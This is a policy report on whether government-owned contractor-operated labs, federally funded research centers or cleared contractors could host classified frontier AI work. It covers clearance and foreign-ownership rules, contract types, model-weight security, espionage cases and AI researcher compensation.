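# Government laboratories, federally funded research centers and cleared contractors as homes for classified AI work

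## The three arrangements and why they are considered for AI

The United States government gives much of its secret research to organizations outside the civil service. The practice goes back to the Second World War, when the Army set up Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to build the atomic bomb and had outside contractors run them. The government now uses three arrangements. In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the government owns the site and equipment, while an outside organization employs the staff and runs the work. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a contractor-run center with a long-term tie to one sponsoring agency and special access to its data. A cleared contractor is a private company, such as Lockheed Martin, that the government has approved to hold classified information for its contracts.

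Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the government wanted their work done in secret, it could try one of these arrangements instead of hiring the researchers itself. The attraction is that this could make recruiting easier. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background paper for Congress, writes that people believed in the 1940s, and still believe, that the government's rigidity makes it hard to recruit and keep scientists. Because contractors operate the centers, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply there.

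### Who owns, employs, directs and profits

Four questions separate the arrangements.

| | GOCO laboratory | FFRDC | Cleared contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the site? | The government | Usually the government; sometimes the operator, with federal money | Usually the company |
| Who employs the staff? | The operating contractor | The operating contractor | The company |
| Who directs the work? | The agency sets the mission; the contractor manages | The sponsoring agency, within an agreed purpose; the contractor manages | The company's managers, within what the contract orders |
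| Who keeps the profit? | The contractor, as a fee | The contractor, if the sponsor grants a fee | The company and its shareholders |

Of the three arrangements, the FFRDC is governed by the most law. In 1967 the chairman of a White House science council sent the agencies a list of criteria for these centers, which Gallo sets out. A center had to do its research under federal direction and get at least 70 percent of its money from the federal government. Its relationship with its sponsor had to last about five years or more. The government had to own most or all of its facilities or pay for them through the contract.

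The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, posted the current version of the rule on July 24, 2025, according to its notice *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025). Under that text, *FAR Overhaul*, a center exists to meet a long-term research need that neither the government nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. In return for its access to government data, staff and facilities, it must be free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. Agreements run for up to five years, and the sponsor may renew them. Gallo notes that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964.

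The rule also allows a university, a group of universities or a nonprofit to run a center. An industrial firm may run one if the center is an autonomous organization or an identifiably separate unit of the firm. The center may not compete with private companies for federal contracts, but its parent may continue its other business. The rule does not in principle exclude an AI company as an operator, though the company would have to show that its commercial products created no conflict of interest. Gallo reports that every defense appropriations act since 1993 has barred the Defense Department from establishing a new center, so a new center for AI would need a different sponsor or a change in the law.

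The three arrangements differ in how their operators can profit. A cleared contractor that does well can raise its share price and pay its owners. The operator of a laboratory or center earns at most a fee, which is what the government pays beyond reimbursing its costs. An FFRDC's sponsor decides whether a fee is appropriate at all, and the agreement must include a plan for any earnings the center retains.

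### How the categories overlap

One organization can fit all three descriptions. "GOCO" (government-owned, contractor-operated) describes property and staffing, "FFRDC" (federally funded research and development center) is a status under the purchasing rules, and "cleared contractor" describes a company's standing with the security authorities. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, works on government sites and is an FFRDC. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) shows that its operator is a subsidiary of Honeywell, a shareholder-owned company. The subsidiary needs its own security approval.

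The list had 41 centers in February 2026. The Energy Department sponsors 16, the Defense Department 10, the National Science Foundation five, Homeland Security three, and Health and Human Services two. Other civilian agencies sponsor the remaining five. Gallo counts 26 research laboratories, ten centers that produce studies and analysis, and five that do systems engineering, which means helping an agency specify and test complicated equipment. A few organizations run several centers, including the nonprofit MITRE, which runs six, and the RAND Corporation, which runs four.

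Most of the money goes to the laboratories. The 41 centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. This was 0.34 percent more than the year before, but slightly less after inflation. The Energy Department supplied 58 percent of the federal funding and the Defense Department almost 23 percent. Sandia and Los Alamos spent the most, at $4.7 billion and $4.1 billion.

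The same statistical report describes FFRDCs as government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) centers. That description fits the Energy Department's laboratories well but is too simple for the rest, since the 1967 criteria allowed a center to work in buildings that the government only paid for. Not every GOCO site is an FFRDC, either. At Savannah River, a nuclear materials complex in South Carolina that the Energy Department owns, the laboratory is an FFRDC run by a Battelle company, while a different contractor runs the surrounding site. Such splits may exist partly because an FFRDC cannot manufacture in quantity unless Congress authorizes it.

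The Defense Department also sponsors 15 university affiliated research centers, which, like FFRDCs, have long-term relationships with their sponsor and access to sensitive information. They must belong to a university and include education in their mission, and they have more freedom than FFRDCs to compete for other contracts.

### What makes information secret

The government classifies information when an official formally decides to protect it because its release would harm national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels based on the expected harm: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it.

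Restricted Data, by contrast, is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, whoever that person works for, until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, about producing plutonium or enriched uranium for them, or about using such material to generate energy.

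Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. When a company trains a model with its own money for its own customers, the weights are a trade secret, however dangerous their theft might be. The Atomic Energy Act does not cover AI models as such, and the executive order applies only once the government has some ownership or control of them. A developer could still guard its weights as strictly as a weapons laboratory guards its designs. From here on, "classified-grade" security means that level of protection, whether or not the weights are legally classified.

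### Three kinds of contract

The form of the contract determines how closely the government examines a company's payroll. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs (those that federal rules let it charge to the government), usually plus a fee. These costs include salaries, so government auditors review them. The Energy Department runs its laboratories this way, under management and operating (M and O) contracts.

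A fixed-price contract pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs. The contractor keeps the difference if the job costs less and takes the loss if it costs more, so individual salaries matter much less to the buyer. But a sensible price has to be set in advance, and for new technology that is often guesswork. Outside the major weapons programs, the Defense Department's current rule, in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026), lets officials use a fixed-price contract for development only if the risk is low enough for realistic pricing and the contract divides that risk sensibly between the two sides. For research or major-system development above $25 million, an under secretary must confirm this in writing. Selling the government access to a finished AI model at a fixed price is straightforward, but training a new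 one for it, when both the cost and the result are uncertain, would probably be much harder to fit under this rule.

An other transaction agreement funds research or a prototype and avoids most of the government's purchasing rules. The two sides largely negotiate the terms themselves. Congress created the authority partly to attract companies that do not normally work for the government. Such an agreement can pay a fixed amount per milestone without requiring the company to change its accounting. It covers payment and deliverables, but any classified work must still follow the security rules.

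### Why the question arises for AI

The first reason is fear of theft. In letters at the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to report every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain access to their weights. He wrote that the theft of one advanced model could wipe out the American lead. Few cases of stolen weights are publicly known, according to Alper's Reuters report on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

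Jacob Coxon, who worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. He called for mandatory background checks and hiring rules like those of the aerospace industry. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* gives no evidence for his estimate, so the case for tighter vetting has to rest on how valuable the companies are as targets.

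The companies and the security agencies do document distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse China-based companies of doing this to American frontier models. The arrangements discussed here protect against spies on the staff and intruders on the network, but they would do little to stop distillation, which works by asking the model questions. A developer that moved its staff into a guarded laboratory and kept selling the model would remain exposed.

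The second reason is political. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026) quotes both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and thinks such nuclear analogies are steering policy off course. Ackerman (2026) wants the state to go further than a crash program. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, he calls for public ownership because he does not trust the present owners with something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer replies to such arguments in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technology brings calls for central management or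 state ownership on the same grounds. The contractor arrangements fall between these positions, since they would give the government secrecy and some control without making the researchers its employees.

The third reason is doubt about whether those researchers would come. A civil-service salary follows a government scale and includes no shares, while an AI company can offer a market salary and a stake in its growth. Location matters too. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that top engineers would go to a startup if the government asked them to live in rural North Dakota. The same article gives an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China. Background checks might therefore be impossible to complete for many of the people a project would want, a problem that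 keeping private pay would not solve.

### The test

The question in every case that follows is whether pay, shares and management can stay private while security is raised to the level required for classified work. These four terms each need a definition.

An employer can offer private-sector pay if it sets its own salaries and has the money for them. A federal compensation cap limits how much of each employee's pay a contractor can charge the government per year. The employer may pay more, but only out of other income. Companies with commercial customers have such income, but the FFRDCs have very little. Businesses supplied $256.7 million of the FFRDCs' research spending in fiscal year 2025, less than 1 percent of the total.

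Shares remain a private-sector form of pay because staff must be able to own part of their employer and eventually sell it at a price that investors set. A university or nonprofit has no shares to give. A laboratory owned by a large corporation could in theory offer the parent's stock, though a breakthrough at the laboratory might barely move the price.

Management stays private if the company's executives choose the research, hire and dismiss people, and change plans without asking an agency first. Every government customer has some say over what it buys. Management stops being private when an agency begins to approve how the company does the work as well as what it delivers.

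Security is classified-grade when the people who can reach the weights or the most sensitive methods have passed government vetting, work in controlled rooms on isolated networks, and undergo continuing checks. It is unclear how many people this would cover. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers that even the strictest of its five security levels would not put a whole company in a sealed facility, because most work in an AI laboratory does not require direct access to the full model's weights. If he is right, a developer could keep most of its offices much as they are. But his argument is about weights, which few people need to access. If the government also wanted to keep training methods secret, the strict rules would have to cover many more of the staff, because researchers know those methods.

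## What classified work demands of a company and its staff

A company needs a facility clearance before any of its employees may see classified information, and each of those employees also needs a personnel clearance. The rules for companies are in the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (32 CFR Part 117). The manual affects who may own the company, who may run it and whom it may assign to classified work, but it does not regulate salaries.

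### Clearing the company

A company cannot apply for a facility clearance itself. Under the current federal rule, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), a federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and the government must have a real need for it to access classified information. An AI developer would therefore need a customer with classified work for it before it could get a clearance, and wanting to guard its commercial models more strictly would not be enough.

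The sponsor's request goes to the agency that supervises the company's security. For most Defense Department contractors, this is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). It checks that the company is organized and located in the United States, has a record of lawful conduct and is not under too much foreign influence. The company discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328.

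Three people at the company must then get and keep clearances: the senior management official (normally the chief executive), the facility security officer, and the official responsible for detecting insider threats. The security officer and the insider threat official must be American citizens, cleared to the same level as the company. DCSA can also require other executives and directors to get clearances, or let the board formally exclude them from classified information. A founder who cannot get a clearance might therefore keep a board seat. A chief executive can be excluded only temporarily, while waiting for a clearance decision.

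A large company can sometimes confine these demands to a subsidiary. DCSA examines the parent and subsidiary separately, and if it decides that the parent needs a clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. Using a subsidiary suits a firm whose classified work has little to do with its commercial business. It would suit an AI developer less, because the subsidiary's researchers could use the parent's newest methods but could not send their own classified results back.

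Even a cleared company may not keep classified material in its offices until DCSA has approved how the company will protect it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2024) defines several kinds of approved storage, from security containers to vaults built to a federal standard. A "closed area" holds material that does not fit in a container or that staff need to keep in use. Computer systems need their own approval, so a developer would need an approved computing cluster to train a model on classified data. If the developer rented that cluster in another company's data center, that company would probably need a clearance too.

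DCSA inspects cleared companies, which also have to report on themselves. They must tell the FBI about possible espionage or sabotage at any site. They must tell DCSA about new key managers, stock transfers that affect control, and talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control. DCSA can revoke the clearance of a company that is unwilling or unable to protect secrets. It can also suspend the company's eligibility for new classified contracts while letting existing ones continue if the customer agrees.

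Nobody outside the agency can reliably say how long this takes. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones's guide on a job site for cleared workers, quotes DCSA as "unable to provide a timeline". Jones reports that, as of December 2025, the agency handled 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returned 67 percent as incomplete.

### Foreign investors and their votes

For an AI developer that raises money abroad, the hardest condition to meet may be the one on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines a company as under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, direct or indirect, to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract. That power can come from shares or a contract. DCSA weighs all the circumstances and has broad discretion, according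 to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. A company under FOCI cannot get a clearance until it removes or contains the influence.

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes the remedies, which become more intrusive as the investor's power grows.

| Remedy | When DCSA may use it | What the foreign investor keeps | What the company accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor has too few votes to elect a director | Its shares and votes | A formal commitment by the board to keep classified information from the investor |
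| Security control agreement | The investor may name a director but does not effectively own or control the company | Its votes and its director | Cleared directors on a government security committee, and strict security and export controls |
| Special security agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Its votes, and one or two directors with a direct voice in the business | The same controls, with three cleared outside directors, and possibly a further permission for the most sensitive information |
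| Proxy agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Approval rights over steps such as a merger, a major sale of assets or a bankruptcy filing | Three cleared American citizens who vote the investor's shares |

Under a proxy agreement, the investor gives up most ownership rights. The three proxy holders must have had no earlier involvement with the company or its owner. They sit on the board and alone elect its other members. The company must also have the structure and finances to survive independently of its owner. A variant, the voting trust, also transfers legal title to the shares. Proxy and special security agreements both expire after five years, and DCSA reviews compliance every year.

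A company with a proxy agreement gets access to everything its clearance level allows. Under a special security agreement, the government may have to make a national interest determination before the company can see "proscribed information". That term covers Top Secret material, Restricted Data, special access programs, secure communications material and sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that agencies keep in separate compartments. ISOO, the government's Information Security Oversight Office, has tried to shorten the process by running the determination alongside the facility clearance. For Restricted Data, communications material and compartmented intelligence, the company still has to wait for the agency that controls the information to agree.

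The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) explains that Congress has removed this requirement for certain companies from the National Technology and Industrial Base, which consists of the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. A British parent company could therefore benefit from the exemption, but a Japanese or Gulf parent could not.

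If a Gulf sovereign wealth fund bought 5 percent of an AI developer without the right to a board seat, a board resolution, the lightest remedy, might be enough. DCSA's example for that remedy is a British investor who holds 10 percent and cannot appoint a director. If a Japanese technology group held 12 percent and could name a director, the developer would probably need a security control agreement, which places no limits on the classified information the company may see. DCSA's example for that agreement is a Danish corporation that owns 25 percent. In both cases the developer could keep the investor's money and its own executives, though under the control agreement some of those executives would need clearances and a place on the security committee.

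The size of the stake is only one factor. If the Gulf fund also financed or hosted the developer's data centers, it would have influence through those contracts as well as through its shares. A Defense Department contract clause, *Disclosure of Ownership or Control by a Foreign Government*, counts any agency or instrumentality of a foreign state as a foreign government. That definition seems broad enough to include a sovereign wealth fund, so DCSA might examine such a fund more closely than a private investor with the same voting power.

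None of the four remedies stops employees from owning shares, but selling those shares could be harder. In a tender offer, employees of a private company sell some of their shares to investors or back to the company. A cleared developer would have to report any sale that affected control, along with any material change in the foreign interests it had disclosed. It could limit such changes by choosing the buyers, but excluding large foreign funds might lower the price its staff received. The rules may also change. The Defense Department proposed a new purchasing rule on foreign influence in May 2026 and took comments until July 6, according to the Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026).

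### Clearing the person

Even at a cleared company, each researcher needs a favorable government decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the particular information. The Institute for Law & AI writes in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that only US citizens can obtain the clearances that much national security work requires. The manual allows a limited access authorization for non-citizens, but the government grants it rarely and not for Top Secret information.

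The estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China is a poor guide to how many people a developer would lose to citizenship rules for clearances. It rests on a chart that AI Frontiers takes from the think tank MacroPolo, which covers roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers and assigns them to countries by their undergraduate degrees. The chart does not record citizenship or count the staff of American AI companies. Someone who studied in Beijing and later became an American citizen can apply for a clearance, while a Canadian with a degree from Stanford cannot. The share of non-citizens at a frontier developer could be well above or below half.

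Citizens also have to wait for a clearance, which the Institute for Law & AI estimates takes several months for Secret and six months to over a year for Top Secret with access to compartmented intelligence. Investigators check an applicant's criminal and financial records and may interview friends, acquaintances and relatives. Some applicants take a polygraph. Past drug use can disqualify people or discourage them from applying, which the institute considers a particular problem in Silicon Valley.

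Vetting continues after an employee receives a clearance. Under continuous evaluation, automated checks look for new records about cleared people between scheduled reinvestigations. Employees must also report foreign travel and foreign contacts. An AI researcher with relatives abroad and colleagues in several countries could have to report many routine trips and contacts.

The employer takes part in this supervision. It must report information, but not rumor, that reflects badly on a cleared employee's integrity or ability to protect secrets. This duty continues after the employee leaves. Courts have protected contractors from defamation claims over these reports. If an employee decides to stop doing classified work, the company must report that too, with the reason. It also needs a graduated scale of punishments for people who break the security rules.

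Classified work makes it harder to publish. A contractor generally needs the customer's approval before it releases any information about a classified contract, even if the information is unclassified. People with access to compartmented intelligence also agree to submit relevant writings for government review. AI researchers build their reputations on papers and conference talks, so some would mind these restrictions more than the background check.

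Each special access program has its own access list, so a Top Secret clearance is not enough to get in. The government can also impose stricter rules for the program's rooms and networks. An executive who is not on the list cannot be told what the company's own staff are doing in the program. Lockheed's secret aircraft division, the Skunk Works, has done much of its work under rules of this kind. At a frontier AI developer, a long-running special access program could reduce private managers' control even if the owners kept all their votes.

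The Energy Department issues its own personnel clearances because it is responsible for Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. Its Q clearance corresponds roughly to Top Secret and its L clearance to Secret, but an L clearance gives access only to the lowest level of Restricted Data. A researcher with a Defense Department clearance would need the Energy Department's authorization to work with nuclear weapons information, although the Energy Department can use the existing investigation. An AI project inside a weapons laboratory would probably have to get Energy Department clearances for many of its staff, even if its model had nothing to do with weapons, because of what else is on the site.

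Employees who get clearances while on a contractor's payroll do not become federal officials, so the clearance itself does not require them to sell stock options or similar holdings. This gives them an advantage over people who join the government. The Institute for Law & AI notes that such holdings can create conflicts of interest during government service, and that selling them for a short appointment is unappealing.

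### Attempts to shorten the wait

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced a way around the sponsorship problem in September 2026. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a startup in a chosen field will be able to submit material such as a product roadmap and compete for a low-cost prototype contract. DIU will then take the startup through the facility clearance process. If DCSA approves the company, DIU will hold the clearance for "a period of years", according to DIU official Sarah Pearson.

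DCSA can terminate a company's clearance when the company no longer needs classified access. A startup may need a clearance to win its first classified contract, and a classified contract to get the clearance. DIU's plan would let such companies join secret discussions and learn what the military wants before they win a major order. Frontier AI developers that already have defense contracts and some cleared staff would gain less from the plan.

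DCSA has also built a faster process for startups with venture capital. Its chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said that companies now get through five to six times as fast because the agency handles people, premises and infrastructure at the same time instead of one after another. Without a published starting point, this speedup can't be converted into weeks saved.

The agency makes a bolder claim about individuals in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), where an official describes using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. The whole wait probably won't shrink as much, since a clearance can also involve interviews, a polygraph and a final judgment about the person. Faster checks also wouldn't help a researcher who is not a citizen.

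### How much protection needs classification?

A developer could avoid most of these burdens if it could protect its models well enough without classified work. RAND's report on model weights offers a scale for judging this. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank defenses by the attackers they should withstand:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take easy opportunities.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
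- SL4: routine operations by the leading state hacking organizations.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organizations.

An SL5 attacker, as AI Frontiers describes it, could have more than 1,000 people, including hackers, spies who recruit employees, and specialists who tamper with hardware before it arrives. It might also measure a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the models inside. The article first implied that any Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5, then corrected this to say that SL5 is necessary only if a project is so strategic that it must keep out states' top-priority operations.

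Many of the defenses do not depend on a secrecy law. After Edward Snowden took documents from the National Security Agency, the agency began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks, watching staff for unusual behavior and commissioning independent audits. An AI company can do all three, and it can also restrict who reads the weights and process them inside protected hardware, a practice called confidential computing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. Of the measures they considered, they ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth.

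Private companies can also sue. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's xAI sued a former researcher, accusing him of taking secrets about its Grok model. According to the complaint, he quit three days after selling about $7 million in company stock and later admitted the theft in writing. Criminal law also protects unclassified technology. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reports that federal prosecutors in 2024 charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with four counts of trade secret theft, each carrying up to 10 years in prison.

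Private employers lack the state's powers to investigate people before they do damage. An employer can commission a background check, but it cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's name. Lying on the government's clearance questionnaire can be a crime, while lying to an employer usually risks only the job. American law also limits when employers can reject people over citizenship or national origin if no law or government contract requires it. Gekker and colleagues conclude that states pose threats to AI developers that no company can handle alone.

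A criminal case at OpenAI shows where these powers might matter, though the allegations remain unproven. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, with using a device to intercept conversations. According to the complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI on September 30 found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. Alfozan was not authorized to use the room, which had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the offices placed him near it about six times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television. The company dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer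 data.

Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors later alleged they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings and conversations, and that he had uploaded some to Dropbox. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the *Financial Times*, puts the recordings at more than 160 hours. Prosecutors also say he was in contact with the Saudi communications minister and searched for internal information about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials.

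Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers say the government has no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and they describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. A judge first ordered him held as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Another judge later questioned detaining him without evidence for a more serious charge. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reported his release on November 25. According to Asianet Newsable, Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as a warning about espionage but did not call it state-sponsored.

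If the allegations are true, OpenAI could have prevented much of the harm without classification, by using locks, cameras and a ban on personal electronics in sensitive rooms. Protecting the weights alone would not have helped, because the recorder picked up conversations. The personnel rules for classified work would have made a larger difference. As a Saudi citizen, Alfozan would normally have had no access to a classified meeting, and a cleared employee would have had to report contacts with foreign officials. Such contacts can look like ordinary networking when an engineer has no clearance.

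Classification does not guarantee security either, as failures at Los Alamos have shown. The strongest argument for government involvement is therefore vetting, because private companies have no good substitute for the state's records and investigators. Gekker and colleagues propose a middle course in which the government would vet staff for access to sensitive AI capabilities and help fund security that companies cannot justify commercially. Some of them disclose that they work for or own part of Irregular, a security company that could profit from the recommendations. The government could open the proposed vetting to non-citizens, which would remove the largest staffing problem that ordinary clearances create.

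## What AI researchers earn and what a federal contract will reimburse

A cleared company may pay its researchers whatever it likes, but the amount the government will reimburse depends on the type of contract and on whether the pay is in cash or shares. Anthropic has published the most detailed financial accounts of any frontier AI startup, and shares make up nearly two-thirds of its spending on staff.

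### Pay at the frontier developers

TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* takes its figures from the financial disclosure Anthropic had to make before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The company spent $1.711 billion on personnel from July to September 2026 and had about 5,300 employees, which is roughly $323,000 per person for the quarter, or $1.3 million over a full year. About $1.1 billion of the total was share-based pay, or some $830,000 per person a year. The other $460,000 or so includes salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

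This average includes support staff, so researchers probably earn more, but a few enormous awards could also lift it far above what a typical employee gets. The share figure also leaves out Anthropic's restricted stock units (RSUs), which turn into shares once an employee has worked for a set time, usually four years. These awards also depended on the company's listing, so Anthropic had booked none of their cost by June 30 and would start only in the quarter of the listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* puts the delayed charge at $8.2 billion on the day of the listing and another $24.1 billion over about two years. The figure of $830,000 a year therefore understates what the company has promised its staff.

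Accountants also record an award at its value on the day the company granted it, which can differ greatly from what the employee ends up with. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received RSUs in June 2025 that the company valued at $9.26 million. At the listing price of $83, those 1,717,000 units were worth more than $142 million. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, got no new shares in 2025, but in 2024 he had received 14 million options, each a right to buy one share for $1.30. Cash salaries are around $700,000 even at the top of the company. In 2025, Amodei's was $654,167 and Rao's was $706,250.

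Salaries below the executive level appear in the applications that employers file for H-1B visas, which let foreign specialists work in the United States. By mid-2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*, OpenAI had listed salaries of $200,000 to $530,000 for 29 technical employees, and Anthropic had listed $300,000 to $690,000 for 14. These figures exclude shares and cover only a small number of employees, all of them non-citizens, who could not ordinarily get a clearance. Still, they are consistent with what the executives earn. A very well-paid AI researcher gets perhaps half a million dollars in salary and the rest in some form of ownership.

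Pay in shares has grown quickly. City AM's *Anthropic* reports that the company's British subsidiary, with 43 employees, spent £12.3 million on wages and £9.6 million on share-based pay in 2024. Shares made up 40 percent of its staff costs that year. Anthropic as a whole recorded $1.2 billion of share-based pay in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 alone.

The largest reported offers rest on weaker evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his best people signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Altman was competing with Meta for those people and had reasons to make its recruiting look desperate, so his figure is best treated as a rumor. OpenAI later announced a $1.5 million bonus to keep its own talent.

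Some researchers turned Meta down despite the money. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying it would be unfair to equally good engineers whom Meta had not approached. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* quotes him as saying that some of his employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". The venture firm SignalFire found that Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for every one it lost, against 2.18 at OpenAI and 2.07 at Meta. This is mildly encouraging for a government project, which could also appeal to people's sense of mission. However, the people who turned Meta down were keeping Anthropic shares that have since risen many times over. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that mission and culture matter more when the competing offers are less than tenfold apart, but a civil-service salary is less than a tenth of what some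 of these researchers get.

### What Anthropic's listing changed for its staff

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. The company had priced them at $83; they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The listing, the biggest in history, raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from private placements with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion based on outstanding shares, or $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares it may still have to issue, such as those promised to staff, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

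Before the listing, employees who wanted cash for their shares depended largely on the company to arrange a sale. In April 2026 Anthropic ran a tender offer for about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion in total, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Only selected shareholders, including current and former employees, could take part. On an exchange, staff can find a buyer on any trading day and see the price first.

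Vesting still restricts employees, who must stay for the agreed period to earn their shares. Lock-up agreements also bar existing holders from selling for a time after a listing. Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The largest release, of about 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on May 17 at the latest, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. The founders and anyone with more than 0.5 percent of the company may have to wait up to 365 days.

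The price can fall a long way in that time. On November 24 the shares closed below $83 for the first time, and the next day they traded as low as $73.85, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). Such a fall would matter little to early employees, since the average exercise price of outstanding options is $2.91. A researcher who joined in the autumn of 2026 has much less protection against it.

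It is uncertain how much individual employees gained from the listing. The options outstanding on September 30 had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* adds the RSUs, values everything at $83 a share and divides by headcount to get nearly $44 million per employee. That calculation ignores what employees must pay to exercise their options, and Anthropic has not disclosed how it distributed the awards. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that 598 employees besides the founders hold at least $100 million each. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million each in vested shares. Both estimates come from models, and Reuters could not verify either. Hill's business also depends on trade in such shares.

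This wealth makes some people easier to recruit for a classified project and others harder. People whose shares have vested can afford to work for a government salary, and some might do it out of conviction. Those with unvested shares would lose a lot of money by leaving. The RSUs outstanding at the end of September covered 1.03 billion shares, worth about $85 billion at the offer price, and most of their holders have to keep working at Anthropic to collect. A national laboratory recruiting one of them would have to replace the lost award or find somebody willing to forfeit it. A cleared team inside Anthropic would avoid this problem because its members would stay on the company's payroll.

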